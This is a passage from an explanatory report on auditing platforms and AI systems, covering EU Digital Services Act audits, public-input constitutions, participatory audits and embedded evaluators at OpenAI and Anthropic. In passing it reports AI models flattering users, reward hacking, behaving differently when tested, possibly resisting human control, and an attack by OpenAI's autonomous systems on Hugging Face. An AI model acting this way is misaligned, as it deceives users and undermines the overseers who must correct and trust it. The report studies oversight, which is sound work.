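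Almost every platform therefore fails overall. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that every audit in the 2024 round except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the 2025 round, 19 of the 23 platforms and search engines audited received a negative overall opinion. According to KPMG, only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. The other two without a negative overall opinion were Facebook and Instagram, so TikTok must have been among the 19.

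The opinions on single duties look much better. KPMG (2026) compared the first two rounds:

| Opinion on a single duty | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The two sets of results are compatible. If an auditor checked 30 duties and each had an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, the chance of at least one negative would be 1 − 0.94³⁰, or about 84%. A negative overall opinion may reflect one minor failure or many serious ones, so readers can infer little from it about a platform's feed.

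KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, calls the change a steady improvement. But the percentages in each round add up to 100 without disclaimers, so they appear to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If so, the figures would improve when an auditor replaced a negative opinion with no opinion, even if the platform had changed nothing. Four platforms also published audits for the first time in 2025, so the two rounds cover different groups of platforms.

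A negative audit opinion can disappear when a platform changes auditors, as happened with X. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the 2024 round to give negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35, even though the Commission was already investigating X. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, which withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation.

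The 2026 round was still incomplete when Scott and Jahangir reviewed it on 1 December, so a full count of its opinions isn't available yet. They warn that the reports don't establish whether companies are keeping people safe.

### Why auditors hold back

Albert reviewed all 19 audits from the first round and found that they mostly checked procedures. Auditors asked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. TikTok's treatment of concentrated content could easily pass such a check, because the company names the risk, describes dispersion as the safeguard and documents both.

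The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended clearer policies on when to carry out a risk assessment before a launch. None said whether a particular feature should have had one.

Auditors also assess the same duty differently. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how they checked eight platforms' rules for disclosing paid promotion by influencers. All eight passed, but the auditors seemed to disagree about what the duty required, and some tested it more rigorously than others. One platform could therefore look more careful than another only because its auditor was more lenient.

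Auditors can argue in their defence that the law sets no agreed benchmarks. Platforms must limit risks to fundamental rights, civic debate and public health, but the law does not define how much risk is acceptable. An auditor who called a feed too repetitive would have to invent the limit. Auditors also argue that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen, and Albert suspects they fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

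Without benchmarks, an auditor has good reason not to declare a feed safe or unsafe. It should still point out that removals are the wrong evidence for dispersion, since that requires no view on how much repetition is too much. The possibility of unseen evidence doesn't justify silence either, because an auditor can reach a conclusion on the evidence it has and list what is missing. The lawyer Daniel Holznagel has questioned whether the law allows these disclaimers, but the Commission had not formally addressed the issue when Albert wrote.

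Clearer benchmarks seem to help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their practices with them. In the 2026 round, Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its whole site, saying the checks would push people towards less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Guidelines on repetitive feeds could give TikTok's auditor a similar benchmark.

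Repeating the cycle has not been enough by itself. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress between the first two rounds in how platforms treated risks to elections and public debate.

The European Commission opened a review of the Act on 4 December 2026 and will take comments until 22 January 2027. Its *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* lists several provisions the review will examine, including complaint systems and codes of conduct. Audits are not on the list, although respondents could still raise them. The Commission aims to finish by November 2027, around the time platforms would publish their fourth round of audits.

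## Public input on the values an AI system should follow

TikTok's auditors had no agreed limit on how repetitive a feed may be, and the companies that tested their chatbots for political bias chose their own definitions of fairness. A company or regulator could instead ask the public to set such standards. It would then have to decide whom to ask, how to combine conflicting answers, and how to turn a statement like "AI should be respectful" into something an auditor can test.

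### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI. A model writes two replies to a prompt, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a written principle, and training makes replies like it more likely. The list of principles is called the "constitution". Anthropic had compiled its own constitution from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to find out what constitution the public would write. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

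A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote on 30 before they could propose any. They cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and off-topic statements, 275 remained.

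One statement the researchers discarded was "The AI should report illegal activity", because the model had no way of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with access to email could report its user to the police, so the statement would now raise a question of values. Moderators should probably keep such statements and let people vote on them.

The researchers then took the statements with the broadest support until they had 95 separate ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to the AI judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

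### Counting support in every group

The researchers measured breadth of support with a score called group-aware consensus. Polis puts people who voted similarly in the same opinion group, and in this experiment it found two groups. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a random member would agree with a statement as (*a* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of members who voted on the statement and *a* is the number who agreed. The statement's score is the product of these estimates across the groups.

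The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from being extreme when only a few people have voted. If three people vote on a statement and all agree, the estimate is 0.8 instead of 1.

In an invented example, 300 people in one group and 100 in another vote on two statements:

| Statement | Larger group agreeing | Smaller group agreeing | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 of 300 | 20 of 100 | 72.5% | 0.18 |
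| B | 195 of 300 | 60 of 100 | 63.8% | 0.39 |

Statement A wins a simple count, but its group-aware score is 271/302 × 21/102, or about 0.18, because the smaller group mostly rejects it. Statement B wins on the group-aware score, with 196/302 × 61/102, or about 0.39. The smaller group has as much influence on the score as the larger one, despite having a third as many members.

But neither statement would have got into the public constitution. The lowest score among the included statements was 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each group when there are two groups. The constitution therefore contains what nearly everybody accepts and leaves out the disputes an auditor would most want settled.

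Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. That seems optimistic, since hardly anyone votes against respect or honesty. They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it.

### What the public's principles changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

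On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution was less biased than the standard model in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The two were equally good at general knowledge and school mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness. The harmlessness gap was 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so raters would choose the standard model about 53% of the time. This gap was only just statistically significant.

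In a comparison with opinion polls, the public-constitution model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, from the very conservative to the very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The lower score isn't a failure, because participants had asked for impartiality, and people can hold firm views on abortion without wanting a chatbot to share them. The model did answer a factual question that the standard model refused. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are sure the landing happened.

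None of these tests measured how well either model followed its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated whether a model trained on a constitution follows a specific principle in it. This is the most important gap for an audit, because an auditor can't infer from a fall in stereotyping whether the model obeys the instruction to give the "most easily understandable" reply.

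The principles can also conflict. Under the public constitution, the model should be as friendly as possible and as objective as possible. If a customer proudly tells the pension chatbot that she has moved everything into the riskier fund, a friendly reply and an objective one may be quite different. The constitution doesn't rank its principles, so the model has to choose, and an auditor could find support for either reply.

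More specific principles would help control how an AI system behaves. *C3AI* cites earlier research in which a few general principles produced a fairly harmless assistant, while specific ones gave finer control.

### OpenAI asks about particular replies

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge examples instead of abstract principles. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions that the company had run pilot studies of a similar size before February 2025.

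The company had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which participants did not read, and compared its rankings with the participants' rankings. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

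The 80% agreement figure depends on how one model interprets the Spec. As OpenAI points out, that model had also learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people fairly often without reading the Spec. OpenAI could check this by running the model again with no Spec, or with a deliberately altered one. If agreement stayed near 80%, we could learn little about the Spec from the figure.

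OpenAI's researchers, and separately a reasoning model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, sets out what happened to the main ones:

| Subject | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Make clear that the Spec allows it, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted |
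| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Allow more of it | Not adopted, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Allow it | Deferred until OpenAI has done more research and product work |

The adopted change still forbids content that exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. But the distinction between broad and tailored content may matter less than it seems, since personalisation added very little to persuasiveness in the UK AI Security Institute's trials. Some content that OpenAI allows could therefore be almost as persuasive as the content it refused to allow. OpenAI still has good reason to be cautious, because a campaign could use tailored messages to promise different things to different voters, and measuring persuasion wouldn't detect that.

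### From opinions to a scoring guide

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in January, describes a method for turning the same participants' views into tests. The participants had also rated possible features of a reply from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

For example, participants wanted replies about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy to include evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, without hinting that poorer people are lazy. An auditor can check a reply for these things much more easily than for "objectivity".

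The full version of the scoring guide weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated +6 on average gets a weight of 6 × 2, or 12. One that a single participant wrote and rated +10 gets 10, since nobody else saw it. One person's strong rating can therefore count for nearly as much as the milder ratings of 16 people. A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total any reply could reach. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt and weights them equally.

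To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 who were new to the project, rank fresh replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons, which makes them a reasonable guide to the group's overall preferences but a poor one to any individual's.

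OpenAI's GPT-5 models generally met about two of the four criteria in the shorter version. Hitzig and colleagues set no passing score and warn that a higher score isn't always better, because the criteria include the crowd's biases.

One example shows how hard the criteria are to apply. A parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The four criteria require the model to avoid expressing personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. It is difficult to do both. The reply from GPT-5's chat version included advice to teach kindness and left blanks for the family's own beliefs. The required affirmation is hard to find in that reply, yet the scorer gave the reply full marks on both criteria. An auditor would need people to check a sample of such judgements.

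### Audits by people without AI training

The public can also examine a system directly through participatory auditing, in which people who use the system or live with its decisions judge it against their own standards. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) tried this with search results in *All Eyes on the Ranker*. They paid 21 people £40 each to attend one of three workshops in Glasgow. Each workshop began with a practice audit of TikTok under the Digital Services Act. Participants then wrote down what mattered to them in search results, and afterward used a search engine that the researchers had built on a copy of Wikipedia.

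They first searched for "famous doctor" with a system that only matches keywords, then with one that uses a neural network to interpret the meaning of a search. On a standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, the keyword system scored 0.09 and the neural one scored 1. Participants also found the neural results more relevant, but they noticed a lack of diversity that the score didn't measure. One group wrote, "All dead? All men?" Most of the doctors were also European.

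In the last task, the researchers planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a woman's biography, which moved it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. Participants accepted the results at first and became suspicious of the biography only after the workshop leaders prompted them several times to look more closely.

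Rezk and colleagues conclude that the neural system's earlier success had earned people's trust and made them less critical. This is plausible, but everyone did the tasks in the same order, so they may have been tired, or may never read search results very carefully. Showing half the participants the manipulated results first would have helped separate these explanations. Most participants were also students or worked at a university, and might be better than average at spotting an odd result.

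Finding a harm is easier than measuring it. In *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people to plan an audit of SPARRA, a Scottish system that predicts who will need emergency hospital care in the next year. Participants worried most that SPARRA would be inaccurate for patients with little access to resources, but they struggled to turn this concern into a test. They wanted to use patients' income or employment status, which the system's data doesn't include.

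Participants mainly suggested comparing the average risk scores of patients with and without good access to resources. But if the poorer group really is sicker, equal averages would suggest a problem with the scores. A statistician could suggest comparing predictions with actual admissions in each group. It seems sensible for the public to name the harm and for specialists to design the measurement. Participants also wanted to know what result would count as a pass. The public may have more to contribute to that decision than specialists, because statistical training doesn't help anyone decide how many dieting videos in a teenager's feed are too many.

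### Small panels and smaller minorities

Even in a panel of 1,000 people, few answer any one question. In OpenAI's project, about 17 people judged each prompt. If half of a random sample that small supported something, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points either way. The 275 Polis statements received an average of no more than about 140 votes each.

The panels also left people out. The American panel did not balance participants by race, because the recruitment company's tools didn't allow it, and OpenAI's accepted only people who could read English. An unrepresentative panel can still discover harms, since a single blind user can report that a chatbot is unusable with a screen reader, but it is much weaker evidence that "the public" supports a rule.

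Even a perfectly representative panel could vote for something that wrongs a minority. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus was meant to prevent this, and statement A in the earlier example shows that it can. But it protects only groups that Polis can detect from voting patterns. Suppose blind people make up 2% of each opinion group and all of them oppose a rule that chatbots should answer with pictures. If everyone else agrees with the rule, it scores about 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, which is as high as any statement scored in the real experiment.

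The score can also exclude a rule that protects a minority. If 95% of one group but only 40% of the other want chatbots to refuse to write insults about immigrants, the score is 0.38 and the rule is left out. Democracies usually address this problem by protecting some rights from ordinary votes. A company could do the same by treating anti-discrimination law and human rights as a minimum, and asking the public only about rules that go beyond it. Somebody still has to decide what the minimum includes, but legislatures and courts have experience making such decisions.

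### When the system helps to write its own standard

Suppose a company releases a chatbot that tells users it loves them. A year later, the company asks the public whether chatbots should do this, and many more people say yes than before the launch. They may have learned from experience that it's harmless, or the chatbot may have changed what they want. In the second case, the chatbot has influenced the standard auditors will use to judge it.

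Some evidence supports this worry. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots made people keener on AI companionship. If a single conversation can shift political opinions, opinions about chatbots are probably no harder to shift. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* treats damage to how citizens form and revise their preferences as a risk that would remain even if developers aligned each AI system.

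The consultations have a similar problem. OpenAI's participants chose among four replies written by its own models, so they could express a view missing from all four only through their comments and the criteria they added. In the American experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because of problems with the data in earlier trials. Those people would have been a useful comparison group, since chatbots had the least chance to influence them.

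Parents, newspapers and advertisers all shape what people want, and nobody disqualifies voters for that. This is a good reason to keep people's answers even if a chatbot has influenced them, but there is still a conflict of interest when the chatbot belongs to the company under audit. It would be fairer to check whether people keep their view after they learn how the chatbot may have affected it and hear the case against it.

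Researchers could also measure the influence. They could randomly assign people to an affectionate chatbot or a neutral one for a month, and ask both groups before and afterwards what rules chatbots should follow. If only the affectionate chatbot's users became more permissive, an auditor would have reason to be wary of a standard based on their views. A company could also survey the public before launching a feature and publish the results, so that later auditors have a baseline.

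Repeated surveys would show whether public opinion is changing. The Collective Intelligence Project runs one such series, Global Dialogues, which asks people in many countries about AI. If each round surveyed 1,000 different people, a rise in support for affectionate chatbots from 40% to 43% could easily be chance, which can produce a difference of about four points. In a country with only 50 participants per round, chance could produce a difference of nearly 20 points. A survey series also has no control group, so even a large and steady rise wouldn't show that chatbots had caused it. If an auditor later finds that the gap between a system and public opinion has narrowed, they would have to check which of the two had changed.

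### Who decides what to adopt

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. In practice, OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which proposals to accept. Tech Policy Press' *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* argues that alignment lets companies control what their models will and won't say. A company that can overrule a public consultation keeps that control.

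Overruling the public is sometimes justified. Participants judged each reply by itself, and OpenAI says that they did not, for example, weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance. Someone had to consider those risks before changing the rules for every user. But a company could dismiss almost any inconvenient answer by saying that people hadn't thought about the consequences.

OpenAI could have tested that explanation by telling the participants its concerns about targeted political messages and asking them again. If most had changed their minds, the refusal would have had public support. If they hadn't, readers would know that OpenAI was overruling an informed opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check even its final proposals with the people whose views they were meant to express.

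Publishing the data somewhat limits a company's freedom. Anthropic's partners released the votes and code behind the public constitution, and OpenAI released its participants' rankings and explained its main decisions not to adopt proposals, so outsiders can look for widely supported proposals that were dropped. They can also compare the next version of the Model Spec with what OpenAI promised, but they cannot make OpenAI adopt anything. A regulator could go further by requiring a company to answer each widely supported proposal by a fixed date and to let an outside auditor check that the changes it accepts are made to the model as well as the document.

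## Independent assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An outside auditor needs access inside a company to confirm that it has changed its model as well as the document describing it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside researchers workspace, company devices and access to models that the public can't use. The companies call these researchers embedded evaluators or assessors.

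One of the projects deals directly with manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which the nonprofit research lab published on 13 November, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. (Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a scoring system to score well without doing the task properly.) Most of the other embedded work examines whether models might resist human control, and is relevant here mainly because it shows what terms companies will accept.

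### Why assessors want to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often got a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before the public can use it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

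OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, illustrates why assessors need to examine procedures as well as models. Tests of the finished model could not have revealed that managers had overridden their own testers' unease.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or competitors. Instead of publishing this information in full, the company can let evaluators read it in confidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

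### Transluce's terms at OpenAI

From early December, Transluce's staff have access to a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), some of OpenAI's alignment tests, documents from its safety cases, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can also run some of their own tests. They have to ask OpenAI for any further access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

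The transcripts are probably the most useful part. If OpenAI had an automated grader that looks for manipulation, it might flag 200 of 10,000 transcripts. Reviewers might then read all 200 and agree that 160 contain manipulation. Suppose they also read 1,000 of the transcripts that the grader passed and find manipulation in 10. At that rate, the grader missed about 98 cases among the 9,800 it passed, so it caught 160 out of 258, or 62%. Because this estimate relies on only 10 missed cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 77%. Even that range would be unreliable if OpenAI rather than the reviewers had picked the 1,000 transcripts.

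Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and supplies the devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for screening, but a company could also use this power to keep out a well-informed critic, and Transluce's announcement doesn't mention any duty to explain a rejection.

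If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at OpenAI. The dispute can then go up to OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee, the part of the OpenAI Foundation's board that provides independent oversight. Should this not settle the matter, Transluce can approach the committee directly. This is better than appealing to the manager who made the original decision, but the final say stays within OpenAI's own structure.

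Transluce controls what its report says. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the committee receives the full version.

A second restriction seems more serious. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found an unreleased model to be unusually manipulative, the committee would learn about it but the public would not, even though a warning would be most useful before release.

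OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced the whole programme on 16 November, also provides for conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and publication delays. A cooling-off period is a minimum gap between working for the assessor and working for the company. An assessor who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to be lenient, and people move between these organisations. For example, Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before working on alignment tests at OpenAI.

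Delaying publication makes sense when a report describes a weakness that others could exploit, since the company needs time to fix it. A delay is harder to justify for a finding that a chatbot makes its users feel guilty. Companies replace their models every few months, so after a long delay the finding could come out when the chatbot has already been replaced.

### The other assessors at OpenAI

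OpenAI also chose Apollo Research, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models) and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months. The team wants to know whether training gives models a reason to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether this happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

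Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of these projects. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training by trial and reward), and will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It could well make the models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an audit.

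Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a manager dropped a test because the model kept failing it. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and there is no written record, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company a lot of control over information that assessors can't find in documents.

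Apollo got one valuable protection in return. OpenAI may not ask it to remove information simply because a finding is unfavourable, though it may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions.

### OpenAI's promise of "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and the field was shaken by details of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that promise.

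Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

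That last rule could discourage the people with the most to say. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, argue in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work openly with outside organisations. The three are hardly neutral about their own dismissals, but an employee who only suspects they are right might still decide against writing to an assessor, knowing that the company will find out.

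OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and directed at the most important safety claims.

The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more, and Anthropic had no standard to follow either. There is also at least a partial standard, AEF-1, in which the AI Evaluator Forum sets out minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

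The disagreement became public in December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the *initial* access OpenAI had intended to give, and objected to an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

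In its announcement, OpenAI had promised Apollo "selected" models, in the plural, and training checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) for the first stage of the work, so the word "initial" doesn't fully answer Meinke. But "selected" leaves OpenAI plenty of discretion, and the talks may still produce more access. The episode shows that an assessor's right to describe its limits has some effect. If Apollo had waited for its final report, it could have told readers only that it had been unable to answer the question.

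### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have workspace and company equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

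| | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four months | Ongoing |
| Access | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Selected models, training records and approved employees | Similar to an employee's |
| Company's power over the report | Can seek redactions; no results on internal-only models | Can seek redactions; must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | Can require redactions; no veto |
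| What the assessor can reveal about limits | Requests refused, and whether redactions mattered | Conditions, refusals and their effect on conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether findings depended on it |

This improves on METR's earlier work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the participating companies' best internal models, but the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

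METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how the redactions work in practice. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

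A redaction can be narrow in purpose and still remove most of what a reader would need. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers how much is missing. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. A second organisation with the same access could reach its own conclusion, and if the two agreed, the redactions would be much less of a problem.

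In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) thinks METR is not independent enough for that trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

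Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that this comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, since a bank can't remove its supervisor, and a regulator can order the bank to change. The objection about social ties is harder to weigh, because few people understand these systems well enough to audit them, and many of those people have worked with or befriended people at the companies.

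METR's conduct so far is encouraging. In a separate review that November, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An organisation that cared mainly about keeping its place inside the company would probably have softened that criticism or left it out.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to distinguish a six-week review of selected tests from a deeper audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor can conclude without relying on the company's unverified claims.

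At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. An AAL-1 audit of the pension chatbot might rule out frequent appeals to guilt in the version the provider supplied, but not that customers were using a different one. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company more broadly. They might rule out an instruction to promote the riskier fund, or a failed test that managers had ignored.

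AAL-3 would leave still fewer assumptions about the company's systems, procedures and risks unchecked. Auditors would need AAL-4 to rule out that the company had deceived them about something important, for example by keeping a second set of logs or showing them a specially prepared model.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for advanced AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Transluce's pilot looks like AAL-1 with unusually good access to transcripts, while METR's position at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2. Neither comes close to ruling out deliberate deception by the company, so a clean report from either would be reliable only if the company had been honest.

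Besides misuse and rogue models, the proposal's four categories of risk include social effects such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. None of OpenAI's November projects covers these effects directly. The same levels could apply to an audit of emotional reliance.

### Who would audit the auditors

A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose making this harder with standard contract terms, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods in both directions. They also want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards, and auditors who did poor work could lose their accreditation.

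People from METR, Transluce and Apollo co-wrote the paper, and their organisations stand to gain if such audits become routine. But they are also asking for someone to have the power to put those organisations out of business, which makes the conflict of interest less worrying.

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) worry that written standards go out of date too quickly to be useful. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gained the ability to interpret and produce images. Early in 2023, the program AutoGPT turned text-only language models into agents that could pursue multi-step plans, a use that no earlier internal audit had tested for. A fixed test can also lose its value if the company learns the questions.

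Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board that keeps revising the rules for how auditors work, as comparable bodies do in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. The board would have auditors examine how a company builds its models as well as the finished product, because some faults, such as tampering with the training data, are invisible in the product. Manheim and colleagues also recommend asking developers to predict a model's abilities before training, so that auditors can see how far the results differ from the predictions.

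For persuasion, a developer could predict before training how many points a new model would move people's opinions. A large error in either direction would suggest that the developer didn't understand what its training was doing, even if the model stayed below every threshold.

A single body could fairly easily combine the two proposals by writing the rules and enforcing them. It could have told TikTok's auditors what evidence a safeguard needs, leaving them less excuse for their silence. But it couldn't decide by expertise alone how much flattery or political slant is acceptable, which is why Manheim and colleagues want the public and other affected groups to stay involved. They also warn that industry can capture standards bodies. That risk is considerable in a field where most of the experts know one another.

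### Evidence from pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays auditors comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, where certain plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution every year. The plants chose and paid the auditors themselves.

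The audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

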